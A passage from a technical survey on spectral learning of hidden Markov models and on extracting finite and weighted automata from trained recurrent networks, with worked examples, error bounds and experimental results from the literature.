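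*A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) gives an algorithm that needs only the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples, and does not guess the hidden states. The prefixes and suffixes are single symbols, so *H* contains the frequencies of pairs, and the shifted block for a symbol contains the frequencies of triples with that symbol in the middle. The algorithm uses the single-symbol frequencies as both the row and the column of ε.

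With exact probabilities, the two coins give

*H* = [[0.322, 0.178], [0.178, 0.322]] and *Hₐ* = [[0.2258, 0.0962], [0.0962, 0.0818]].

The block already has rank 2, so there is nothing to truncate and *R* can be left out. Solving *H M*(`a`) = *Hₐ* gives

*M*(`a`) = [[0.772, 0.228], [−0.128, 0.128]],

with the initial vector (0.5, 0.5) and the final vector (1, 1). After reading *w*, this machine holds the probabilities of *w*`a` and *w*`b`. After `a`, for example, it holds (0.322, 0.178). It computes the same function as the original HMM in different coordinates, without identifying the two coins.

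Hsu and colleagues require every hidden state to have a positive initial probability, and both *T* and *O* to have rank *m*. Under these conditions, the block for pairs also has rank *m*. The condition on *O* requires at least as many symbols as states and rules out any state whose emission probabilities are a mixture of other states' probabilities. For instance, if the person with the two loaded coins also had a fair one, its probabilities would be halfway between those of the loaded coins, and the condition would fail. Some restriction is necessary because learning HMMs in general is computationally hard under cryptographic assumptions.

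The error bound adds up the absolute errors in the probabilities of all strings of length *t*. To keep this total below *e* with high probability, the number of sampled triples must be of the order of

(*t*²/*e*²) × *m* × (1/(σ_O² σ_H⁴) + *n*₀/(σ_O² σ_H²)).

Here σ_O and σ_H are the smallest of the *m* singular values of the emission matrix and the block for pairs, respectively, and *n*₀ is how many of the most common symbols it takes to make up nearly all the probability. For natural language, *n*₀ can be much smaller than the vocabulary size.

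The singular values can easily dominate this bound. In the coin example, σ_H is 0.144. If the person switched coins 40% of the time instead of 10%, one toss would be less useful for predicting the next, and σ_H would drop to a quarter of that, 0.036. The term with σ_H⁴ in its denominator would then be 256 times as large.

This bound also gets worse for longer strings. But Hsu and colleagues proved a bound for predicting the next symbol that doesn't depend on the length of the sequence so far, because each new symbol helps correct earlier errors about the hidden state. The proof also requires that, in every state, every combination of symbol and next state has at least some fixed positive probability.

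### How large should the block be?

A larger block captures more of the sample, but it also has more entries to estimate. Earlier bounds on the total error grew with the size of the block, which seemed to be a reason to keep it small. Denis and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't depend on the size at all. They measure the error by the largest singular value of the difference between the estimated and true blocks. For *N* sampled strings with average length *L*, this error is, with 95% probability, at most about

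3.3 √((*L* + 1)/*N*),

even if the block is infinite.

This is because a string with ℓ symbols can be cut in only ℓ + 1 places, so it contributes to at most ℓ + 1 cells, no two of which share a row or column. The largest singular value of its contribution is therefore at most 1, however large the block is.

Denis and colleagues tested the bound on 11 problems from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata. Most of the samples had 20,000 strings. The actual errors were between 0.003 and 0.0064, while the new bound gave 0.026 to 0.085 and an older bound gave 0.086 to 0.194. The new bound is still roughly ten times the actual error, but it removes the statistical reason for using small blocks. The computational reason remains, because the full blocks for these samples had between 170 million and 27 billion cells, nearly all of them zero.

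The learner can also count the sampled strings that begin with *uv*, instead of those that equal it. This uses more of the data, but one long string adds to many cells in the same row, which makes the estimates noisier. Denis and colleagues suggest a compromise that gives a string less weight the further it continues beyond *uv*.

A model can be poor even when the error in the block is small, because the distance between the learned column patterns and the true ones depends on the error divided by the smallest non-zero singular value of the true block. In a further test with 3,000 columns, Denis and colleagues found that the largest number of rows gave the most accurate patterns for nine of the 11 problems, but for six problems the patterns were still far from the true ones.

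*Low-Rank Spectral Learning with Weighted Loss Functions* (Kulesza, Jiang and Singh, 2015) also recommends the largest possible sets of statistics, whatever the model's rank. For a smaller block, a learner can cut each sampled string at a random point and use the two parts as a prefix and a suffix. Balle and colleagues proved in *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models* that, with enough strings, this very probably gives a block of full rank if every string has a positive probability and the target's weights meet a mild condition.

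### Negative probabilities

The learned matrix for `a` in the coin example contains the weight −0.128. With exact frequencies this is harmless, because the positive and negative terms add up to the right probabilities. With estimated frequencies they may not cancel correctly. If a string's true probability is 0.0001 and the estimate is off by 0.0003, the model may give it −0.0002. The guarantee of Hsu and colleagues allows this, because it limits only the size of the error, not its direction.

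*A Sober Look at Spectral Learning* (Zhao and Poupart, 2014) found that negative probabilities were frequent in experiments with two HMMs, one with 4 states and 8 symbols and the other with 50 states and 100 symbols. More data and a better choice of rank generally reduced the share of negative probabilities.

The simplest remedy is to replace negative values with zero, or with a small positive number if every string must have some probability. Hsu and colleagues point out that clipping joint probabilities to the range from 0 to 1 can only reduce the total absolute error. But the clipped values may no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them can increase the error. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (Ma and Rodu, 2023) limits a related problem, the build-up of errors over a long sequence, by projecting onto a simplex, which is the set of all weighted averages of a few fixed points.

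It would be better to learn only models that never give a string a negative probability, but *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (2020) explains that this property is undecidable for models of this kind. Requiring all the weights to be non-negative would solve the problem but exclude some legitimate targets, because certain distributions have a finite weighted automaton but no finite HMM. Zhao and Poupart conjecture that adding such a requirement to spectral learning would make it NP-hard.

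### Likelihood and local loss

Zhao and Poupart also compared spectral learning with EM. Spectral learning was more accurate on the small HMM when it had enough data and the correct rank, but EM did better on the large one with the same amount of data. EM looks for the parameters that make the whole sample most probable, whereas the spectral algorithm uses only pairs and triples, not any further information in longer strings. Local optima caused less trouble than they had expected. They suspect that in some settings EM converges to the right answer as the data grow, but they haven't proved it.

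Balle and colleagues found a similar trade-off on real text. They trained models on the sequences of word classes, such as noun and verb, in 39,832 English sentences. The best spectral model with randomly chosen prefixes and suffixes predicted the wrong class 61.3% of the time. The best EM model was wrong 57.9% of the time, but EM was about 100 times slower to train.

They also showed that spectral learning optimizes a loss defined by its own equations instead of likelihood. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sides of *H R M*(*s*) = *Hₛ R* for every symbol *s*, plus those for the equation with the final vector. It is local, because it depends only on a finite block. Minimizing it over *R*, the matrices and the final vector together is hard, so the spectral method first gets *R* from the singular value decomposition and then finds the matrices and the final vector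 by ordinary least squares.

Balle and colleagues then changed the problem so that a computer can find the best solution directly. They remove *R*, keep one coordinate for every suffix, and add a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the symbol matrices, placed side by side. The penalty favours matrices of low rank, and the user can adjust its strength continuously instead of choosing a whole number of states. The change reduced error most for targets with small singular values. For one target whose smallest singular value was about 0.01, it reduced the error at 200,000 samples from 0.0399 to 0.0317. But the optimization problem is much larger, and its number of variables grows with the square of the number of suffixes.

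Spectral learning is still a standard baseline. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses it as one of the benchmark predictors in a study of language models on sequences from HMMs. *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2025) lists it with Baum–Welch among the established methods, and proposes training an HMM's parameters the way transformers are trained, by predicting the next observation.

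### When there are more states than symbols

An HMM can go through four hidden states in a fixed cycle, emitting `a`, `a`, `b` and `b`, with only the starting state random. Its transition matrix has rank 4, but its emission matrix has only two columns and so has rank at most 2. The pairs `aa`, `ab`, `bb` and `ba` each have probability 1/4, as they would for a fair coin. The block for pairs therefore has rank 1, and the algorithm learns a fair coin from it. That model gives `aaa` a probability of 1/8, although the HMM can never produce it.

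Longer prefixes and suffixes solve this particular problem. When each is two symbols long, every prefix determines the next two symbols, and the block has rank 4. But with a two-symbol alphabet, a block for prefixes and suffixes of length *k* has 4ᵏ cells, so this is practical only if short prefixes and suffixes are enough.

Short windows of output are not always enough to learn an HMM. *Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (Sharan, Liang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two different 16-state cycles whose outputs look the same in every window of fewer than 8 symbols. A simpler case is an HMM whose hidden state never changes, which is like picking one of *n* loaded coins and tossing it forever. The order of the tosses carries no information, so a window of *t* tosses provides only *t* independent numbers, one fewer than the number of possible counts of `a`. With 20 coins there are 39 unknowns,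 20 for the coins' biases and 19 for the probabilities of picking them. The learner therefore needs windows of at least 39 tosses, and there are more than 500 billion strings of that length.

Sharan and colleagues did find a large class of HMMs that a learner can recover from a polynomial number of samples. Each hidden state must lead to only a few others, short cycles must be improbable, the transition matrix must preserve differences between distributions over the states, and the emission probabilities must be random and concentrated on a few symbols. For HMMs whose observations are vectors, *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (2018) gives a polynomial-time learning guarantee after small random changes to the parameters, even when the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the HMM has states.

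Outside such classes, learning can require too much computation or too many samples. *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) showed that without the rank conditions, learning HMMs is as hard as learning parities from noisy data, which researchers widely believe to be intractable. Sharan and colleagues studied HMMs whose hidden state moves at random on a network with many connections per state, and whose emission probabilities are random over a small alphabet. They showed that, with high probability, a polynomial number of samples from such an HMM doesn't contain enough information to determine its parameters even approximately. The same transition matrices are easy to learn when there are at least as many symbols as states.

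## How is a finite automaton extracted from a trained recurrent network?

Spectral learning uses only the strings that a process happens to produce. A trained neural network is easier to investigate, because anyone with a copy can run it on any string and see the numbers it computes along the way. Extraction uses this access to build an automaton that reproduces the network's behaviour. A person can then read the automaton's states and transitions, and a program can check whether it ever accepts a forbidden string, neither of which is practical with the network's thousands of weights.

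### Networks that read one symbol at a time

A recurrent neural network (RNN) that classifies strings has three parts: a starting vector, an update function that computes the next vector from the current one and the next symbol, and a classifier that accepts or rejects the final vector. The vector is the network's hidden state. In the simplest kind, the Elman network, the update is

*h*′ = tanh(*U h* + *V x*),

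where *h* is the current vector, *x* is a vector that stands for the symbol, and training determines the matrices *U* and *V*. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. GRUs and LSTMs, two more widely used kinds, have more elaborate update functions that control how much of the old vector to keep.

Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number that starts at −0.9575. At each symbol, the network doubles this number, adds 4 if the symbol is `a`, and applies tanh. It accepts if the final number is positive. While it reads only `b`'s, the number stays at −0.9575, because tanh(2 × −0.9575) = −0.9575. After `a` it is 0.970, after `ab` 0.959, after `abb` 0.958 and after `aa` 0.99999. Once the number is positive it stays positive, so the network accepts exactly the strings that contain an `a`. A DFA with two states accepts the same strings, although the hidden number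 can take infinitely many values.

The values in this example form two groups, one for each state of the DFA. Larger networks often form similar groups. Weiss (2021) notes in a set of slides that when simple RNNs learn a regular language, they cluster their hidden states into something resembling an automaton for it. Most early extraction methods rely on this clustering.

### Cutting the hidden states into cells

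In 1996 Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles proposed dividing the range of each number in the network's hidden vector into *q* equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden vectors into cells, which become the automaton's states. The procedure starts in the cell containing the network's starting vector, feeds each symbol to the network and records which cell the new vector falls in. It repeats this from every new cell it reaches. A single vector from each cell determines whether the cell accepts and where its transitions lead.

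With *q* = 2, the one-number network has one cell for negative numbers and one for positive numbers, and the extracted DFA is the correct two-state one. With *q* = 100, the values 0.970, 0.959 and 0.99999 fall into three cells, although they all mean that the string contains an `a`. Minimizing the extracted DFA can merge such duplicates, but only after the procedure has explored them all.

With *d* hidden numbers there are *q*^*d* cells. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 hidden numbers, which gives 256 cells for *q* = 2, but 50 hidden numbers would give more than a quadrillion. The procedure explores only the cells it can reach, but when Weiss and colleagues ran it with *q* = 2 on their own networks for up to 1,000 seconds each, it never finished. The partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states, yet covered almost no strings of length 1,000. On the strings they did cover, their accuracy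 was often above 99%. That may only mean that nearly every vector had its own cell, in which case the DFA was little more than a record of the network's answers.

Another approach is *k*-means clustering, which divides a sample of hidden vectors into *k* groups of nearby vectors. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) describes one version, which runs the network on sample strings, records the hidden vector after every prefix and clusters these vectors. Each cluster becomes a state, and a vote among its vectors determines whether the state accepts and which state each symbol leads to. The number of states no longer grows with the length of the vector, but someone has to choose *k*. If two vectors that should belong to different states land in the same cluster, the procedure cannot separate them.

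### The network as a teacher for L*

Weiss and colleagues start with one cell and split it only when L* shows that they need to. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply exact learning to a trained RNN. To answer a membership query, they run the network on the string. For an equivalence query, they explore two machines in parallel. One is the DFA that L* has proposed, and the other is the network with its hidden vectors sorted into cells:

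1. Pair the cell of the network's starting vector with the start state of the DFA.
2. Feed each symbol to both machines. Pair each new cell with the DFA state reached by the same string, and continue the search from there.
3. If the network and the DFA classify one of these strings differently, return it as a counterexample.
4. If the search reaches a cell that already has a different DFA state as its partner, find a suffix that distinguishes the two DFA states. Add this suffix to the strings that led to the cell, and run the network on the results. If the DFA is wrong about any of them, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise, split the cell and start the search again.
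5. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the DFA.

Step 4 works because L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so some suffix must distinguish the two states. When that suffix is added to both strings, the DFA accepts one and rejects the other. If the network agrees with the DFA on both, its two hidden vectors lead to different answers after the same suffix, so they shouldn't share a cell. If the network disagrees on either string, the DFA is wrong.

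To split a cell, Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points with the widest possible margin. Their version can draw curved boundaries. Each split adds exactly one cell, however many numbers the hidden vector contains.

Suppose a network has learned the even-even language and its hidden vector has two numbers. To keep the example simple, assume that there are only four different vectors:

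| What the network has read | Hidden vector | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| even `a`'s, even `b`'s | (0.9, 0.9) | accept |
| odd `a`'s, even `b`'s | (−0.9, 0.8) | reject |
| even `a`'s, odd `b`'s | (0.8, −0.9) | reject |
| odd `a`'s, odd `b`'s | (−0.8, −0.8) | reject |

L* first proposes the same two-state machine as in the earlier run. Both symbols lead from the start state to state `a`. From state `a`, the symbol `a` leads back to the start state, and the symbol `b` leaves the machine in state `a`.

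- *First search.* There is only one cell, paired with the start state. After `a` the network is still in this cell, but the DFA is in the state `a`. The empty suffix distinguishes the two DFA states, and the DFA is right about both ε and `a`. So the cell needs splitting. The boundary runs halfway between the two vectors, and every other vector belongs with the nearer one.
- *Second search.* The vector for `b` is nearer to the one for ε, so the two share a cell. But the DFA is in different states after ε and after `b`. It is right about both strings again, so this cell needs splitting too.
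- *Third search.* The vector for `ab` and `ba` shares a cell with the vector for `a`. After `ba` the DFA is back in its start state, while the partner of this cell is the state `a`. The empty suffix again distinguishes the two states, but this time the DFA is wrong, because it accepts `ba` and the network rejects it. L* receives `ba` as a counterexample.

The result would be worse if the network's three rejected vectors were close together and far from the accepted one. After the first split, all three would share a cell paired with state `a`. The search continues from only one vector in each cell, so it would try `aa` and `ab`, find no conflict and accept the wrong two-state machine.

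Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against this. They supply one accepted and one rejected string and check every proposed DFA against both. They also make the first split much finer than the later ones by dividing the space along the coordinates in which the conflicting vectors differ most. They used 10 coordinates, which gives up to 1,024 cells.

Every counterexample from this search is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. The final DFA therefore has no unnecessary states, since L* adds a state only when the network's classifications require it. However, the search needs the network's hidden vectors. A learner who can see only whether the network accepts a string can still use random tests, but not this method.

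### What the experiments found

The standard benchmark is Tomita's 1982 set of seven small languages over two symbols, the fifth of which is the even-even language. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on each, and their method recovered the correct DFA from every network in under two seconds.

They then trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random DFAs with 5 or 10 states and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases the method accepted a DFA identical to the training target. Many of the other extractions ran out of time with a DFA that was larger than the target but agreed with the network on almost all test strings. For one target with 10 states, the last DFA had 155 states.

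The next test was a language that no DFA can recognize. It contains all strings of letters and brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 strings each, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. They ran L* for 400 seconds with either their own search or random tests:

| | Own search | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
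| Nesting depth reached, GRU | 8 | 2 |
| Nesting depth reached, LSTM | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement with the GRU on its training strings | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| Agreement with the LSTM on its training strings | 99.98% | 94.19% |

Each successful counterexample let L* learn one more level of nesting. Such strings are hard to find by chance, because of the 614,656 strings of length 4 over 28 symbols, only `(())` has balanced brackets nested two deep. The search through the GRU's hidden states also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Clustering with up to 100 clusters produced only rough approximations of the language to depth 3.

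The method also exposed errors in networks that had seemed perfect. The three networks below classified all their training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly:

| Training language | A string the network wrongly accepts | States in the last DFA after 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| simple email addresses | `25.net` | 134 |
| the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | `aca11` | 118 |
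| simple lists in square brackets | `[[,]` | 441 |

In the digits example, L* proposed the correct DFA for the training language after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found `aca11`, which the network accepts even though it contains none of the digits from 2 to 5. An extraction method that stopped at the expected DFA would have missed this error. Random tests on the email network found no counterexample in 400 seconds other than the string supplied at the start.

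An RNN can get a perfect test score and still make such errors because the test strings came from the same source as the training strings. Weiss and colleagues made many of the rejected examples by changing a few characters in accepted ones, so the test did little to measure accuracy on other kinds of strings. They conclude that test-set results for RNNs should be interpreted with extreme caution. In the journal version of their paper, Weiss, Yahav and Goldberg add that RNNs are unlikely in practice to generalize exactly to the concept they were trained on.

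The large DFAs are harder to interpret. The DFAs for digits and lists agreed with their networks almost perfectly, but the 134-state DFA for email addresses did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues regard a large DFA as a sign that the network has learned something complicated, but a few isolated mistakes can also make a DFA large. If a network follows a small DFA except on one string of 20 symbols, an exact copy may need about 20 extra states to recognize that string. L* cannot treat the exception as noise, which is one reason extraction became very slow on networks that hadn't generalized properly.

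### Can a program check that the copy is exact?

When the search ends without a conflict, the DFA agrees with the network's current partition but may still disagree with the network itself, as in the example with three rejected vectors in one cell. In the experiments, the method accepted a 2-state DFA for an LSTM with a 5-state target, and the DFA matched the network poorly. Weiss and colleagues suggest a finer first split in such cases but leave a guarantee of equivalence to future work.

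For one class of networks, no program can provide such a guarantee in general. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studies RNNs that give each string a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. At each step, the network computes a probability for each possible next symbol and for the end of the string. A string's weight is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and its end. The networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and they calculate with fractions of unlimited precision.

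With unlimited precision, one hidden number can store a stack of bits as the digits of a fraction. Two stacks are enough to imitate any computer program, so a network can run a program while it reads a string. The proof uses an automaton with one state and the alphabet {`a`}. At each step, it continues with `a` or stops, each with probability 1/2, so a string of *n* `a`'s has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

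For any program, one can build a network that runs it, one step for each `a`. Until the program halts, the network, like the automaton, gives `a` and the end of the string a probability of 1/2 each. When the program halts, a hidden number changes from 0 to 1, and the probability of another `a` rises to 2/3. So the network matches the automaton if and only if the program never halts. A method that could always decide whether the two match could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

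It follows that no program can compute the distance between such a network and an automaton, because the distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent. A program can compare them on strings up to a given length, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that this can take exponential time. If the weights of all strings add up to 1, a program can find out whether the network and the automaton ever differ by more than, for example, 0.01. It lists strings until their total probability is at least 0.99 in both models. No remaining string can then have a probability above 0.01 in either model, so the two can't differ by more than 0.01 on any of them. This problem is still NP-hard when the length of the strings is limited.

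These results don't directly cover the extraction of DFAs from classifiers. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether a program can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings whose weight in the network reaches a given threshold, as well as the equivalence problem for networks that use tanh. Computers store each number with a fixed number of bits, so an RNN running on one has finitely many hidden vectors and is technically a DFA. Checking it exhaustively is possible in principle but impractical, because a hidden vector of 100 32-bit numbers can take 2³²⁰⁰ values.

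### Guarantees from random tests

A learner can allow a small error rate instead of requiring exact agreement with the network. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) proposed an algorithm that builds an approximately correct DFA from a neural network. Such methods replace equivalence queries with tests on random strings, using Angluin's formula for the number of strings to draw. They require only the network's outputs, so they work the same way for an Elman network, an LSTM or any other classifier of strings.

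As with the 20-bit password, random tests can easily miss rare strings. Among random strings of ten symbols, only about one in 4,500 has balanced brackets nested two or more deep. So if the network has learned the bracket language correctly, a DFA that rejects all nesting beyond depth 1 will usually pass a random test for a 1% error rate.

Random tests are more useful for checking a specific requirement. In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) directly learn an approximation of the set of strings that the network accepts but the requirement forbids, without first extracting a DFA for the network. For the email network, the requirement might be that every accepted string contains an `@`, and the set would then include `25.net`. Random tests can still miss violations that are rare in the test distribution.

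Researchers have since extended this approach beyond DFAs. An earlier method for learning a class of nested languages from RNNs combined random tests with a search through the hidden states. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) replaces both with random tests on trees, which represent the nesting, so it needs only the network's answers. It uses the same formula for the number of draws.

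### Tests that follow the hypothesis

Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine active learning with conformance testing, which uses the proposed automaton to choose test strings rather than choosing them purely at random. The tests don't require access to the network's hidden vectors.

The best-known form of conformance testing is the W-method of Chow and Vasilevskii. Each test string consists of a prefix that takes the hypothesis to one of its states and then through one transition, a few arbitrary symbols, and a suffix that distinguishes states. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), if a black box passes all the tests and has no more states than the hypothesis, the two are equivalent. Allowing for extra states in the black box requires more arbitrary symbols in the middle, and each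 extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the size of the alphabet.

The bracket language shows why this helps. Suppose L* has built a DFA that is correct to depth 7. The DFA has nine states, one for each depth from 0 to 7 and one for rejected strings. Each state has 28 outgoing transitions, which with the empty string gives 253 prefixes. The middle part has 29 possibilities, since it is either empty or a single symbol. Eight suffixes, with zero to seven closing brackets, distinguish the states. This gives 253 × 29 × 8 = 58,696 tests, including the string of eight opening brackets followed by eight closing brackets. A random generator would have to pick this string from more than 10²³ strings of the same length. It could also find a longer counterexample, but Weiss and colleagues' random tests never got past depth 3.

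The W-method's guarantee is little help for a trained network, because nobody knows a useful limit on the network's number of states. The method's tests can still find counterexamples without such a limit.

The choice of learning algorithm affects how much testing is needed. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, which uses a discrimination tree. Both learn the same model if the tests find every counterexample. L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing, because filling in a whole table reveals some states without a counterexample. Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm needs *n* rounds for a DFA with *n* states. This can help when the network's behaviour isn't regular, because the learner can stop after any round and keep its current model.

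### Merging states with similar hidden vectors

Merrill and Tsilivis extract a DFA by merging states, without equivalence queries. Like RPNI, their method starts from a tree of sample strings, and the network labels each prefix as accepted or rejected. The method then merges two states if they have the same label and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above 0.99. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Finally, the method minimizes the DFA.

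The threshold of 0.99 makes sense if the network is *saturated*, meaning that the numbers in its hidden vectors are all close to −1 or 1. The vectors are then approximately corners of a cube. Merrill and Tsilivis's networks have 100 hidden numbers, so two corners that differ in one coordinate have a similarity of 0.98, and the threshold merges only vectors at the same corner. When they lowered the threshold to 0.5 for the language of repeated `ab`'s, the method merged too much, and the DFA accepted only the empty string.

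Merrill and Tsilivis trained Elman networks on the seven Tomita languages and gave their merging method 300 strings of ten symbols for each language. The method found the correct DFA every time for the first six languages and in three of five runs for the seventh, where its average accuracy was 99.6%. Clustering with 20 clusters did just as well on the first six but was only 57% accurate on the seventh. For the even-even language, about 25 strings were enough for the merging method. These languages are small, and Merrill and Tsilivis leave larger alphabets and state spaces to future work.

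Merrill and Tsilivis also found that further training made extraction easier, even after the networks had reached 100% accuracy on their validation strings, which took one or two passes through the training data. For the sixth Tomita language, they extracted DFAs from a network after 2 passes and again after 20. The network was equally accurate at both points, but extracting the correct DFA took far fewer strings after 20 passes. For the first six Tomita languages, the merged DFA also tended to have fewer states before minimization as training continued.

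Their tentative explanation is that training increases the network's weights, which pushes the hidden numbers closer to −1 and 1. The one-number network from the start of this section shows the effect. If we multiply all its weights by 10, it still accepts the same strings, but its hidden number is within a billionth of −1 or 1 after every symbol, so the network effectively has two states.

This argument applies best to Elman networks and GRUs. Merrill and Tsilivis cite earlier findings that these networks cannot count without limit under realistic precision, but LSTMs can. A DFA extracted from an LSTM may therefore be only a finite approximation of a machine with a counter.

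### Later work

Some researchers are still improving the search through hidden states. For example, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud keep L* as the learner but use hyperplanes (flat boundaries in higher-dimensional spaces) to divide the hidden vectors for equivalence queries.

Some methods skip the separate extraction step. *DeepDFA* (2024) introduces a network that resembles an RNN during training but can be read as a DFA afterward. In a comparison with extraction from a trained RNN, its DFAs were more accurate and closer to the target in size. The method suits someone who has labelled strings and wants a DFA, but it can't be used to explain an RNN that is already trained.

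Other work replaces the DFA with an automaton that has a stack. A DFA can represent the bracket language only up to a fixed depth, but a stack can store each opening bracket until the matching closing bracket appears. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) shows how to learn such automata from labelled strings with RPNI. The method first labels each closing symbol with the opening symbol it matches, so the learner doesn't have to track the stack. Someone must specify in advance which symbols open and close a pair.

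DFAs also assume a finite alphabet, which is a poor fit for sensor readings or prices. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts automata that can store a few numbers and compare later inputs with them. One example automaton recognizes a rising market by storing the last low, the last high and the previous price. A DFA would first need the prices sorted into a fixed set of ranges, and it could not distinguish two prices in the same range.

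Hong and colleagues also check whether small changes to the input would change the answer. They can check this exactly for the extracted automaton, even when the changes make the sequence longer or shorter. If they find a nearby sequence that the automaton classifies differently, they run the neural network on it. If the network's answer changes too, they have found an instability in the network. If it doesn't, the automaton is wrong, and they can use the sequence to correct it. The guarantee that the automaton agrees with the network is still statistical, as in Mayr and Yovine's method.

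## How are weighted automata extracted from networks that output probabilities?

A DFA can copy a network that only accepts or rejects. But most recurrent networks for text are language models, which output a probability for each possible next symbol after each symbol they read. Suppose such a network has perfectly learned the process from the section on spectral learning, in which someone tosses one of two loaded coins and occasionally switches to the other. Any sequence of `a`'s and `b`'s is possible, so a DFA for the possible sequences has one state and accepts everything. It doesn't capture the network's predictions, in which the next symbol is `a` with a probability of about 72% after `aaa` and 28% after `bbb`. Accepting only symbols above a cutoff would preserve a little of this information, but a cutoff of 50%, for example, would treat 51% and 99% the same.

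### Filling a Hankel block by asking the network

In *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018) applied spectral learning to a trained network. They filled the block *H* and the shifted blocks with values computed by the network instead of frequencies from a sample. Each value is the product of the probabilities the network assigns to each symbol in the string and to the string's end. The method requires neither the training data nor the hidden vectors.

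This removes the sampling error, but a network's Hankel matrix can have infinite rank, so the small singular values that the method truncates may reflect the network's real behaviour rather than noise.

To choose prefixes and suffixes, Ayache and colleagues draw a random string, picking each symbol with equal probability. They add all its prefixes to one list and all its suffixes to the other, and repeat until the lists are long enough. For example, `abb` contributes the prefixes ε, `a`, `ab` and `abb` and the suffixes ε, `b`, `bb` and `abb`. They expect strings generated by the network to work better, but use random ones to keep the method general.

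With *p* prefixes, *s* suffixes and *k* symbols, there are *ps*(*k* + 1) cells to fill. For 800 prefixes and 800 suffixes, that is 3.2 million cells with 4 symbols and more than 15 million with 23. The number of queries is lower because many cells correspond to the same string.

Ayache and colleagues trained networks on the 48 problems of the PAutomaC competition and on two real datasets. They scored the automata in two ways:

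- *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a set of strings. They divided the network's perplexity by the automaton's, so a ratio of 1 means that the automaton predicts as well as the network.
- *NDCG* compares the five next symbols that the automaton ranks highest with the network's top five. A perfect ranking scores 1.

The perplexity ratio was close to 1 on all but two of the 48 problems, and an automaton with only five states reached 0.998 on one problem. The rankings were less consistent. At least eight problems had an NDCG below 0.7 on the competition's test strings, and one of these scored 0.44 despite a perplexity ratio of 0.93. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best over all the ranks and block sizes tried, as judged on the evaluation strings themselves.

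The extracted automata also often gave strings negative probabilities. Perplexity requires a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers, so Ayache and colleagues replaced every negative value with 10⁻³⁰. On data from fuel sensors in trucks, they had to do this for more than 40% of the strings at high ranks. The perplexity stayed near its best possible value, so they conclude that the network gave those strings extremely low probabilities.

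### Searching for counterexamples with regression

Spectral extraction has no equivalence query, so it will not reveal when the chosen prefixes and suffixes miss part of the network's behaviour. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) adds a search for counterexamples that uses the network's hidden vectors.

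The learner adapts the algorithm for learning weighted automata to tolerate noise by ignoring singular values below a threshold. If the search returns the same counterexample twice, the learner has probably ignored an important singular value, so it lowers the threshold.

The DFA search in the previous section assigned each hidden vector to one state. A weighted automaton holds a whole vector of weights, so Okudono and colleagues use regression to fit a function that translates the network's hidden vectors into the automaton's vectors. The search then works as follows:

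1. Start with a queue that contains only the empty string.
2. Take the string with the highest priority from the queue and run it through both machines. If their outputs differ by at least a set tolerance *e*, return it as a counterexample.
3. Check the translation on earlier strings whose translated vectors are close to this one's. If it is wrong for any of them, fit it again using all the strings tried so far.
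4. Count the earlier strings whose translated vectors are close to this one's. If there are at most *M*, add every one-symbol extension of the string to the queue. Their priority is the distance from this string's translated vector to the nearest earlier one, so the search prefers unexplored regions.
5. If the queue is empty, accept the automaton.

For an automaton with *n* states and final vector η, two vectors *x* and *y* count as close if

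Σ ηᵢ²(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² < *e*²/*n*.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their outputs then differ by less than *e*. But this bound applies only to the current outputs. For example, the counting automaton with the vector (*k*, *k* + 1) has the final vector (1, 0), so the second number doesn't affect closeness, even though it will be the output after one more `a`.

The search may also never end, because the translated vectors can be so scattered that the queue keeps growing. In their experiments, Okudono and colleagues accepted the automaton once the most promising string had more than 20 symbols.

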